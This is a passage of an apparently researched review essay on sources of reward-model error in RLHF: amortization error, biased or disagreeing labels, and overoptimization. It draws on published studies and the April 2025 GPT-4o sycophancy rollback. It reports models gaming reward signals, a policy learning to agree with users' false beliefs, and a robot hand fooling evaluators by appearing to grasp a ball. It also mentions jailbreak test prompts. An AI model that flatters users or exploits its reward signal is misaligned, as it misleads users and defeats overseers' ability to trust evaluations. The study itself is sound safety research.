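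A wrong simulator can therefore cause two errors. The first is the difference between the truth and MCMC's answer, which comes from the simulator and cannot be removed by a better network. The second is amortization error, the difference between MCMC's answer and the network's. Suppose the simulator leaves out a headwind that shortens a throw from 15 meters to 13. The network has trained on many throws of about 13 meters, so its answer will match MCMC's, and both will be wrong about the angle. For a throw of 40 meters, the network's answer can also differ from MCMC's, because nothing in training determined the network's answer at that distance. Only this second error supports the view that sharing a network is the problem.

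In *Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control*, Gloeckler, Manzano-Patrón and colleagues (2026) measured this disagreement on real brain scans. Their network infers which of several models produced the data, along with that model's parameters. When they restricted it to an overly simple model, its answer moved further from the posterior that the model implies. In a curve-fitting task, they trained networks for 24 hours on families of up to about 10³⁰ possible models. Prediction error stayed near its minimum for families of up to about a billion models, then rose as training covered a smaller fraction of the family. For the largest families, the networks' estimates were also further from the true posterior. Larger networks reduced this error, which fits the view well, as does the rise in error as coverage shrank.

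One remedy is to widen the training data. Kühmichel and colleagues describe adding outliers to the simulations, which makes the network much more robust but somewhat less accurate on ordinary data. For a reward model, the equivalent is to collect human comparisons of unusual responses. People can judge a new kind of response by reading it, though not always well, whereas the reward model has to score it using patterns it learned from other responses.

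### Reward models on new and reworded inputs

One way to test this view on reward models is to change an input without changing which response is better. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 edits to response pairs from RewardBench, a widely used benchmark in which one response in each pair is known to be better. The edits included paraphrases, typing errors, extra quotation marks and changes to the layout of computer code. A person should usually prefer the same response before and after such an edit. If the reward model's ranking changes, the fault is more likely in the network than in the human judgment it approximates. However, a language model wrote the paraphrases, and the team checked only a small number of edits for changes in meaning.

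All ten leading reward models tested lost accuracy, and some edits took models below chance. One cause is the formatting of RewardBench's math problems, where every correct solution gives its final answer in a LaTeX box and every incorrect one gives it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut accuracy from over 95% to 73% in one case. The models ranged from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, and accuracy dropped by similar amounts in the larger and smaller ones, so more capacity alone does not fix this kind of error.

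Better coverage helped more. Wu and colleagues trained a new reward model with a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. For comparison, they trained a second model with the paraphrases as ordinary extra data, giving them the same target scores as the originals. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when they edited the test inputs.

| | Standard training | Paraphrases as extra data | Penalty for different scores |
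|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 15.3 | 12.2 | 7.9 |
| Hard chat | 16.6 | 12.9 | 8.7 |
| Safety | 9.2 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 20.7 | 18.2 | 15.8 |

The penalty also helped with edits the model had not seen in training. On chat prompts, it nearly halved the average drop for edits other than paraphrasing, from 15.9 to 8.3 points. Like Shu and colleagues' noise, it makes the network smoother, in this case across different wordings of the same response. But accuracy on the unedited chat pairs fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. On safety prompts, accuracy was lower with the penalty even on the edited pairs (73.1% against 75.3% without it), possibly because the training data contained no explicit safety examples. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since used the same benchmark to test another training method meant to make reward models more robust.

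*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which came from people's conversations with chatbots and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Much of this drop could come from the change of format rather than the new prompts. For most prompts, the model must pick the one correct response out of four instead of two. A model that beats each incorrect response 90% of the time would pass only 0.9³, or 73%, of such tests if its errors were independent.

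Differences between domains are more informative. The top-ranked reward model picked the correct response 98.4% of the time when the others were off topic and 96.7% of the time on safety prompts. Its accuracy was only 77.6% in math and 66.3% on prompts with precise constraints, such as "Answer without the letter u". Such constraints are probably uncommon in preference data, but the benchmark does not relate accuracy to how often each kind of prompt occurred in training, so its results don't directly confirm the frequency argument.

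Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models on two sets of comparisons. One set improved accuracy on safety and staying on topic, while the other was better for factual accuracy. Combining them gave a higher average than either alone for every starting model tested, as better coverage should. In math, though, the starting model mattered more than the comparisons. Reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat ones built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models, because Qwen was already strong at math. A reward model's coverage therefore also depends on what its starting model had already learned.

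The same paper tested a shift in prompts by using 17 reward models to train a language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Results were much worse when the reward model had trained on different prompts from those used in PPO, as poor coverage would predict. Results also fell sharply when the reward model and the language model came from different starting models, even for reward models with high benchmark scores, and missing prompts do not explain this drop.

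### Whether judging is simpler than generating

One reason to expect reward models to generalize well is that judging an answer is often easier than producing it. Checking a solved sudoku, for example, is easier than solving one. If human judgment follows fairly simple rules, a network should learn them from limited data and apply them to new inputs.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, use this argument to explain why training a language model with a reward model usually works better than direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on human comparisons. This is puzzling because a reward model cannot add information that the comparisons lack. In their experiments on summarizing Reddit posts, a language model trained directly beat human-written summaries 49.7% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. A second pass over the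 same comparisons raised this to 52.2%. When they instead trained a reward model on those comparisons and used it to rank the language model's new summaries for further training, the rate rose to 59.3%.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proposes that the reward model learns a simple rule for judging and further training then finds a policy that does well by that rule, while direct training has to learn the more complicated task of writing from the same comparisons. In support, the paper reports that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of up to 25 summaries almost as well as one the size of the policy. Making the reward model larger than the policy did not clearly help. Reward models also generalized better, on familiar and unfamiliar data, than the scores implied by a directly trained policy.

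The paper also tests two tasks in which judging should be about as hard as writing. In the first, two-word summaries, the extra training with a reward model raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the second, summaries were scored by their word overlap with a hidden reference summary. A reward model would need to have the reference to judge this exactly, and a model that had it could copy it. The extra training brought no gain on this task (0.352 against 0.354). The advantage of reward models seems to depend on the task, as the argument predicts.

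Even where judging is simple, the network may learn the wrong simple rule. Preferring the answer in a LaTeX box is simpler than checking the mathematics, and it would have picked the correct answer in every math pair in RewardBench. A bias toward simple rules can therefore produce both good generalization and the errors that Wu and colleagues found.

Some judgments are also inherently difficult, because checking an argument can mean working through it again. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared their best standard reward model, which scores in a single pass, with OpenAI's o3-mini, an early 2025 model that reasons before answering. At its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini picked the better response on 89.8% of reasoning problems and all of the coding problems, while the reward model did so on 75.5% and 78.6%. The reward model did better on knowledge questions,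 at 76.6% against 67.5%. Using a single pass for every input may leave errors on reasoning problems that training on more comparisons of the same kind would remove only slowly.

### Larger preference datasets

Liu and colleagues also provide the largest test of whether more data helps. They gathered 40 million comparisons, mostly from public datasets, and selected 26 million for training. Their main reward model has 8 billion parameters and starts from the same language model as its predecessor, which they had trained on about 80,000 comparisons. The new model averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks, compared with 69.1 for the predecessor.

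The largest gains came where style and substance conflict. The RM-Bench benchmark includes a hard set in which the worse response has the more attractive style. Accuracy on that set rose from 49.3% to 86.5%, while accuracy on the easy set, where style and substance agree, rose from 70.5% to 97.0%. If the better response in ordinary training data usually also has the more attractive style, hard pairs are rare, and by the frequency argument they should gain most from better coverage.

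Larger reward models also scored higher. With the same 26 million comparisons, models built on Qwen3 averaged 70.9 with 0.6 billion parameters, 75.2 with 1.7 billion, 77.8 with 4 billion and 79.3 with 8 billion. From the smallest to the largest, accuracy on factual errors in RewardBench 2 rose from 58.2% to 79.8%, but accuracy on precise constraints rose only from 40.0% to 49.1%. Swamy and colleagues, however, had found little benefit from a larger reward model on Reddit summaries. This may be because judging one kind of summary takes fewer rules than judging every kind of request.

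Part of the selection process counters the frequency problem. After each round of training, Liu and colleagues tested the reward model on comparisons that people had carefully checked. For every pair it got wrong, they looked for up to eight similar pairs to add to the training data. For a pair it got right with predicted probability p, they looked for 8(1−p), rounded up, which is one pair at 95% and four at 55%. Inputs that the model handles badly thus make up a larger share of the next round's data, and errors on them count for more in the average loss.

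The quality of the comparisons mattered more than their number, however. In tests on an earlier, 16-million-pair version of the dataset, adding 12 million unselected comparisons did not improve the starting model, while 290,000 carefully selected ones were enough to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Selection can improve coverage, but it also removes incorrect labels, and several results suggest that the gain came from better labels. The average score rose by 0.4 points when annotators rechecked comparisons by reading only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they also followed detailed guidelines and could use search engines and run code.

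Liu and colleagues then reversed the labels on comparisons that their selection process had rejected and added them to the training data. The 8-billion-parameter model's average rose from 85.8 to 88.6. A larger network would only have learned the errors in the original labels more accurately.

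## The view that the error comes from the labels and the preference model

Another explanation is that most reward-model errors come from the labels, or from the formula that turns labels into scores. On this view, a network that fitted its labels perfectly would still score some responses wrongly.

### What a wrong simulator does

In simulation-based inference, the posterior is correct only if the simulator describes how the data arose. In the earlier example, the simulator leaves out a headwind that shortens throws from 15 meters to 13. Assume that throws at a given angle have a standard deviation of 1.5 meters. If one throw lands at 13 meters, exact inference with a flat prior gives a 95% interval of 10.1 to 15.9 meters for the average distance, which includes the correct value of 15. If 25 throws average 13 meters, the interval narrows to 12.4 to 13.6 meters and excludes 15.

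More real throws therefore concentrate the exact posterior more tightly around a wrong angle. Simulating more throws only helps the network reproduce that posterior, because the simulator still has no headwind.

In a reward model, the Bradley-Terry formula serves as the simulator. If people choose for reasons other than quality, the fitted scores measure something else.

### Quick and considered judgments

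Labelers often judge within seconds, as Christiano and colleagues' contractors did. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes amortization in people as learning fast pattern recognition that approximates the result of slower deliberation. By that description, a quick label is already an approximation of the labeler's slower judgment before any network is trained on it.

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues tried to predict slow judgments from a dataset made up mostly of fast ones. They collected about 25,000 probability judgments from more than 800 people. In one task, people guessed which of two quantities was larger, such as a blue whale's weight in kilograms or 50,000. They answered within 15 seconds, then could revise their answer over the next 60 seconds and again over another 180. In the other task, they judged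 whether politicians' statements were true, with a search engine and up to eight minutes in total.

Slow judgments were more accurate, but by less than the team had hoped. Early answers were often near 50% and moved toward 0 or 100% with time, while confident early answers changed less. On the estimation task, the best algorithm predicted people's slow judgments with a mean squared error of 0.098 when it trained on all the slow judgments, and 0.114 when it had them for only about 3% of cases. Always predicting 50% gave 0.138, so fast judgments plus a few slow ones kept about 60% of the improvement. That algorithm pooled different people's answers to the same question and ignored the question's content, so it could not have handled a question that nobody had answered, as a reward model must. Evans and colleagues also warn that their dataset has serious limitations, partly because the fast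 and slow judgments were so similar.

Considered judgment also differs from truth. People hedge and are sometimes wrong, so predicting the correct answer with full confidence matched their slow judgments worse than always predicting 50% (0.216 against 0.138). Developers have to decide whether they want a reward model to capture considered judgment or truth before they can say how large its target gap is.

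### Annotators who disagree

A reward model's input usually doesn't include who labeled a pair or what that person was thinking about. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this information hidden context. The paper analyzes a reward model with unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the scores it can assign, so the results hold even with no amortization gap.

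Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are in this group, and mentioning the grant lowers the benefit to each of them by 1 unit but raises it by 20 units for each low-income user. The average benefit of mentioning it is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. But the response without the grant wins 80% of comparisons, so a reward model that fits the comparisons perfectly scores that response higher by ln 4, or about 1.39.

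If the grant information were worth only 2 units to low-income users, the average benefit would become −0.4, but every label would stay the same. No algorithm can distinguish the two cases using comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that every deterministic method of learning from comparisons ranks average benefits incorrectly for some population, however many labels the method has.

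They also prove that if every pair of responses is equally common in the data, the scores from a Bradley-Terry fit instead rank responses by their average chance of beating the others. This is the Borda count, a voting rule that can disagree with the majority. Suppose 60% of people rank a short answer first, a detailed one second and a rambling one last, while 40% rank them detailed, rambling, short. The short answer beats the detailed one 60% of the time. But the detailed answer wins 70% of its comparisons on average and the short one only 60%, so the detailed one gets the higher score. If the rambling answer weren't in the dataset, the short one would score higher.

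Labelers can exploit this. If the 60% falsely ranked the rambling answer above the detailed one, the detailed answer's average would fall to 40% and the short one would rank first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the fitted scores still rank responses by average benefit if disagreement acts like random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every response. Disagreement can distort the ranking when people disagree more about some responses than others, as with the grant.

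They tested the effect on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which labelers judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The hidden context is the criterion the labeler used. The table shows how often each reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers.

| Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
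|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Combining the labels produced a compromise that matched neither set of instructions. Part of this error could still come from the network, since a better network might infer from the prompt which criterion applies.

### Judging what seems to have happened

Labelers can also agree and still be mistaken about what they see. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behavior.

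Lang and Forré describe a person's values as weights on features of behavior, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. A behavior's true value is the sum of each weight times the degree to which its feature is present. The evaluator's feedback is calculated with the same weights, but it uses the degree to which the evaluator believes each feature is present. If grasping has a weight of 1 and the evaluator mistakenly believes that a hand in front of the ball is grasping it, the behavior has a true value of 0 but gets feedback of 1. Asking more people who watch the same video gives the same wrong answer.

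If developers knew what evaluators believed, they could attribute the feedback to the believed behavior and learn, correctly, that people value grasping. The feedback still may not determine every weight. If evaluators always believe that the hand either grasped the ball and moved smoothly or did neither, developers can learn only the sum of the two weights. The ambiguity disappears if evaluators' beliefs vary enough to separate the features that can occur separately in reality.

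### Labelers who favor agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when the user is wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) trace how it passes from biased labels to a trained policy. They too assume unlimited data and unrestricted scores.

Let A be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. Reinforcement learning with the usual KL penalty, taken to its optimum, multiplies each response's probability under the starting model by e^(br) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Here r is the reward and b is the strength of optimization, equal to 1/β in the earlier formula. The change in how often the policy agrees is then

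rate after − rate before = Cov(A, e^(br)) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(br), and both it and the covariance are taken over the starting model's responses. Agreement rises exactly when this covariance is positive, meaning that agreeing responses have more of the weight e^(br) on average. For weak optimization, e^(br) is close to 1 + br, and the condition becomes a comparison of two means: agreement rises if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

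The gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses comes from the labels. Shapira and colleagues take every pair with one response of each kind, compute the log odds that labelers prefer the agreeing one, and average these log odds. If people's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula, this average equals the reward gap.

One of their test prompts asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and the user guesses that it can. Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time and labelers prefer agreement in 60% of mixed pairs. A reward model that fits these labels with no error gives the two kinds of response rewards that differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With b = 1, agreeing responses get a weight of 1.5 and correcting ones a weight of 1, so Z is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 = 1.15. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105, and agreement rises by 0.105/1.15, from 30% to 39%.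 With b = 5, it reaches 76%. Best-of-8 selection would choose an agreeing response whenever at least one of the eight agreed, which happens 94% of the time.

The average reward gap can be negative even when labelers prefer the agreeing response in most comparisons. Suppose they prefer it 60% of the time in nine-tenths of mixed pairs, but in the remaining tenth it is so bad that they prefer it only 1% of the time. They prefer it in 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log odds are −0.09, so very weak optimization reduces agreement slightly. With b = 1, agreement rises to 37%, because optimization suppresses the few terrible agreeing responses and favors the others. Comparing average rewards can therefore predict the wrong direction when optimization is strong.

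Shapira and colleagues also measured the reward gap in three public reward models. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and this share was similar for reward models from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. As n grew, best-of-n selection made a language model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on prompts where the correcting responses had the higher average reward.

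These measurements confirm the link from reward to behavior better than the link from labels to reward. The experiment did not measure what labelers would have chosen on the same prompts, so a network could have learned "agreement is good" from other kinds of pairs. The agreeing and correcting responses also came from different instructions, and Shapira and colleagues note that part of the gap could reflect a preference for an encouraging style. However, they cite earlier evidence that people favor responses matching a user's beliefs even after controlling for truthfulness.

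### Biases in high-scoring reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. To test for sycophancy, they kept only questions on which a reward model already gave the correct answer its highest score. They then added a user's suggested answer to the prompt and measured how often the reward model favored responses that agreed with it.

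| | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older model) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

Because of the filter, lack of knowledge cannot explain these errors. The two models built on Llama 8B have the same size and architecture, but one agreed with wrong suggestions almost twice as often, which suggests that the difference comes from their training data and methods. Size also matters, since the two Skywork models built on Qwen share a training pipeline and the larger one agreed with wrong suggestions little more than half as often. If the labels alone caused the errors, a larger network should not have helped this much.

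Fein and colleagues also found that accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty, and that every model preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge. The older model favored long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove that preference, penalized long correct answers so much that they sometimes chose short wrong ones. Changing the position of the correct option in a list changed the results by 2 to 28%.

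To reduce a bias, the team averaged the network's internal activations separately over two contrasting sets of answers, such as hedged and direct ones, and removed the direction of the difference before the network computed its score. This worked for uncertainty and length in all five models and for position in three. Applying all the corrections together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Because the method needs no new human preferences, its success suggests that the networks often had better information than their scores reflected. The method failed for sycophancy, where it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without harmful side effects, such as less agreement with correct ones.

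### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

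The condition on average rewards shows how a change in weights could have this effect. Suppose the primary signal favors correction by 0.5 and user ratings favor agreement by 1. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined reward favors correction by 0.2. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it favors agreement by 0.1, so optimization changes direction even though neither signal has changed.

Before release, the update did well on offline evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company decided to launch based on the user results. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

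The A/B test had much the same flaw as the added reward signal, because both measured whether users liked a response soon after reading it. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Thumbs ratings also come from the person who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic rewards than independent labeling does, because users who believe a misconception in their own prompt will tend to approve of responses that agree with it.

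The episode is strong evidence that ordinary tests can miss a target gap, but weaker evidence about the gap's exact cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. Its primary reward signal apparently discouraged sycophancy, so the fault lay partly in how the company combined its signals.

### Repairs and the assumptions they need

One way to correct for a wrong simulator is to add an error term and infer it along with the angle. *Misspecification-robust Sequential Neural Likelihood* does this with adjustment parameters, which let the model account for features of the data that the simulator cannot reproduce. For the thrown ball, the observed distance would be the simulated distance plus an unknown shift. If the prior for the shift is centered on zero with a standard deviation of 2 meters, the interval from 25 throws widens from 12.4–13.6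 meters to about 9–17, which includes the correct 15. More throws at the same angle would barely narrow it, because distance alone cannot distinguish a headwind from a different angle. A second measurement, such as flight time, might distinguish them.

Generalized Bayesian inference changes how strongly the data affect the posterior. It multiplies the prior by e^(−w × loss), where w is the weight on the data and the loss measures how badly an angle fits them. With the negative log likelihood as the loss and w = 1, this is ordinary Bayes. With w = 0.04, the 25 throws count as one, and the interval is 10.1 to 15.9 meters again. Other losses limit the influence of outliers, but that would not help here because the headwind affects every throw. The analyst still has to choose the weight and the loss.

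The corresponding repair for labels is to assume an error rate. Suppose labelers choose one response over another 80% of the time. If they make no errors, the scores differ by ln 4, or 1.39. If they randomly choose the wrong response 10% of the time, they actually prefer the first response 87.5% of the time, and the scores differ by 1.95. If the error rate is 20%, they always prefer the first response, and the difference has no upper limit. All three error rates fit the labels equally well.

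A wrong assumption about errors can also make the scores worse. In the muscle example, labelers preferred agreement 60% of the time because of a bias. A developer who assumed that 10% of the labels were random errors would infer an underlying rate of 62.5% and raise the reward for agreement from 0.41 to 0.51.

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single one. In one version, each response has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 is

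Φ((μ₁ − μ₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. The spread represents disagreement among people or criteria, so it need not shrink as data accumulate. On the HH-RLHF data, this version attributed 53% of the variation in scores to the responses themselves when the labels mixed both criteria, compared with 89% for helpfulness labels alone and 77% for harmlessness labels alone. It had detected the hidden context without information about which criterion each labeler used.

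Detecting disagreement did not by itself prevent jailbreaks. Ranking responses by their average score gave harmful preferences on 30.5% of jailbreaks in this version and 32.1% in another, compared with 25.1% for the standard reward model. Ranking them by the bottom 1% of each distribution reduced these rates to 20.3% and 13.4%, with helpfulness accuracy of about 66% for both. Using this rule means deciding that a response some people strongly object to is worse than one nobody minds. That is appropriate for jailbreaks, but it could also suppress the Pell Grant advice.

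Latent-variable reward models make more detailed assumptions. In *VRM*, Liu and colleagues infer how much each aim matters for a prompt. They assume that these weights follow a Dirichlet distribution and that the features of the response follow normal distributions. Their model raised accuracy on RewardBench's safety comparisons from 76.7% to 85.4%. But GPT-4 produced its training labels, and GPT-4o judged the language models trained with it, so the results do not show that people weigh aims in this way.

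For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts a penalty from the reward of each agreeing response. In the muscle example, the penalty is 0.41, equal to the bias, and the policy still agrees 30% of the time, as it did before training. The correction requires detecting agreement reliably, which is difficult when a user only implies a belief. It also applies only to prompts where the user is wrong, so someone has to know the truth in advance.

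Defenders of the network explanation can reply that each of these repairs replaces the Bradley-Terry assumption with another assumption about how people judge. Lang and Forré's method has the same problem because it needs a model of what evaluators believe. They relax this requirement to a model flexible enough to cover the true beliefs and suggest building one from a large pretrained network, but their work is theoretical. The reply is correct, and the Pell Grant example shows why more comparisons cannot settle the matter, but it does not make the labels any better.

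Collecting different information from users can help. If they rated how much each response was worth to them, ordinary least-squares regression would recover the average benefit, and mentioning the grant would score higher, provided that a rating of 20 meant the same thing to everyone. Developers can also improve the conditions in which people judge. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 experiments, detailed guidelines and search tools helped far more than having annotators reread the same conversations.

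## The view that the error comes from optimizing against the reward model

On this view, even small, rare errors in a reward model can do serious harm, because training searches for the responses that the model overrates. A better network or better labels would let developers optimize further before the harm appeared, but it would still appear eventually.

### How a search finds errors

Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning make high-scoring responses more common, whether the responses are good or the reward model merely overrates them.

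Suppose one in 10,000 of a language model's responses has a flaw that raises its score by 10, and all the others score about the same. The highest-scoring of 1,000 samples has the flaw 9.5% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 has it 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning with b = 1 multiplies the probability of a flawed response by e^10, or about 22,000, before rescaling, so 69% of the trained policy's responses have the flaw. Yet an error this rare would hardly affect the reward model's measured accuracy.

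Underrating a response matters less than overrating one. If the reward model underrates one response in 10,000, the search picks another. A reward model whose errors average zero over ordinary responses therefore overrates, on average, the responses that the search selects.

Ordinary amortized inference doesn't have this problem. If Hough and Bloom's network were wrong about one pair of stars in 10,000, about one in 10,000 of its results would be wrong, because nobody chooses which stars to observe in order to get the output they prefer.

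### Measuring overoptimization

The founding experiment is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Overoptimization means pushing a reward model's score so high that the quality it is supposed to measure falls. Measuring this with people would take many judgments, so the team replaced them with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They kept 10% of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

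Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score, set to zero at the start, followed a different curve for each method:

- best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial slope, and β determines how soon the curve turns down. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is 1.25 at d = 2.5, which corresponds to 6.25 nats, or choosing the best of roughly 1,400 responses. At 10 nats, the gold score has fallen to 1.16. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and declines more gradually.

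Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, the curve fitted to the earlier data predicted the new gold scores well, which is the best evidence for the formula. The second formula has less support. Its slope is infinite at the origin, so it probably fails for very small amounts of optimization.

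Larger proxies had a smaller β and reached higher gold scores. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Making four passes over the same comparisons was no better than making one, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons did improve results. Gold scores for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not overoptimize more. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It did not raise the gold score at a given divergence, though this result may depend on the training settings.

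One test prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. A 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge" from ten responses, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole answer above the sponge, which most people would call a mistake. The experiment measures only how far the proxy departs from the gold model, so it doesn't capture any difference between the gold model and people.

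With the gold model as the standard, the labels are right by definition, so there is no target gap. One score per response can also reproduce the gold ranking exactly, so there is essentially no approximation gap. That leaves amortization error as the only error the policy can exploit. The network explanation and the optimization explanation therefore describe the same error but differ on why it matters. In support of the network explanation, Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss gave equal gold scores at best-of-1,000, regardless of how they combined model size and amount of data. If that holds generally, reducing average error also makes a reward model safer to optimize.

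### Selection on noise

The simplest model of overoptimization treats the proxy score as the gold score X plus independent noise Z. If both are normally distributed, Gao and colleagues show that responses with proxy score c have an average gold score of

E[X] + (c − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If both averages are zero, the variance of X is 1 and the variance of Z is 0.5, the fraction is 1/1.5, or two-thirds. Responses with a proxy score of 3 then have an average gold score of 2. The difference of 1 is noise that the search selected along with quality. The table applies the formula to best-of-n selection.

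| Responses to choose from | Average proxy score of the choice | Average gold score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.88 | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 3.07 | 2.05 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 3.97 | 2.65 | 1.32 |

The shortfall grows, but the gold score keeps rising because every extra point of proxy score brings two-thirds of a point of real quality. More noise would shrink that fraction but never make it negative, so this model cannot produce the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Either the noise has a different distribution or something else causes the decline.

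*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a different kind of noise, heavy-tailed error, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Suppose one response in a million mistakenly scores 10,000. A policy that writes it 1% of the time raises its average reward by 100 and moves less than 0.1 nats from the starting model. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed error, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence and no more real quality than the starting model. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises real quality without limit.

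They then tested two open reward models. The scores were mostly close to a normal distribution, with no clear sign of heavy tails. They also ran an automated search for text that one of the models, with 7 billion parameters, would score highly. The best text it found was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These tests measured scores rather than errors, but they make it unlikely that rare, enormous errors caused the decline. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

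Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to responses outside the proxy's training data. In their example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy will learn to score longer answers higher, and optimization will make answers longer than anyone wants.

The error within the range of the training data can be tiny. Suppose an answer of L hundred words has a true quality of 6L − L², which peaks at 300 words. A reward model trained only on answers of 100 to 200 words has learned the straight line 2 + 3L, which is exact at both ends of that range and never off by more than 0.25 in between. A test on answers of those lengths would therefore find the model nearly perfect. At 300 words, however, it predicts 11 when the true quality is 9. At 500 words, it predicts 17 when the true quality is 5, the same as for an answer of 100 words.

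### How much optimization a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Beyond K ≈ log M, the comparisons don't contain enough information to guide further optimization.

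Their theory imagines a large pool of possible responses. Each has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The pairs to compare are fixed without knowledge of the rewards, and the starting policy also chooses without that knowledge, so its average reward is μ. For any policy that uses the comparisons, the average gain Δ over μ satisfies

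Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

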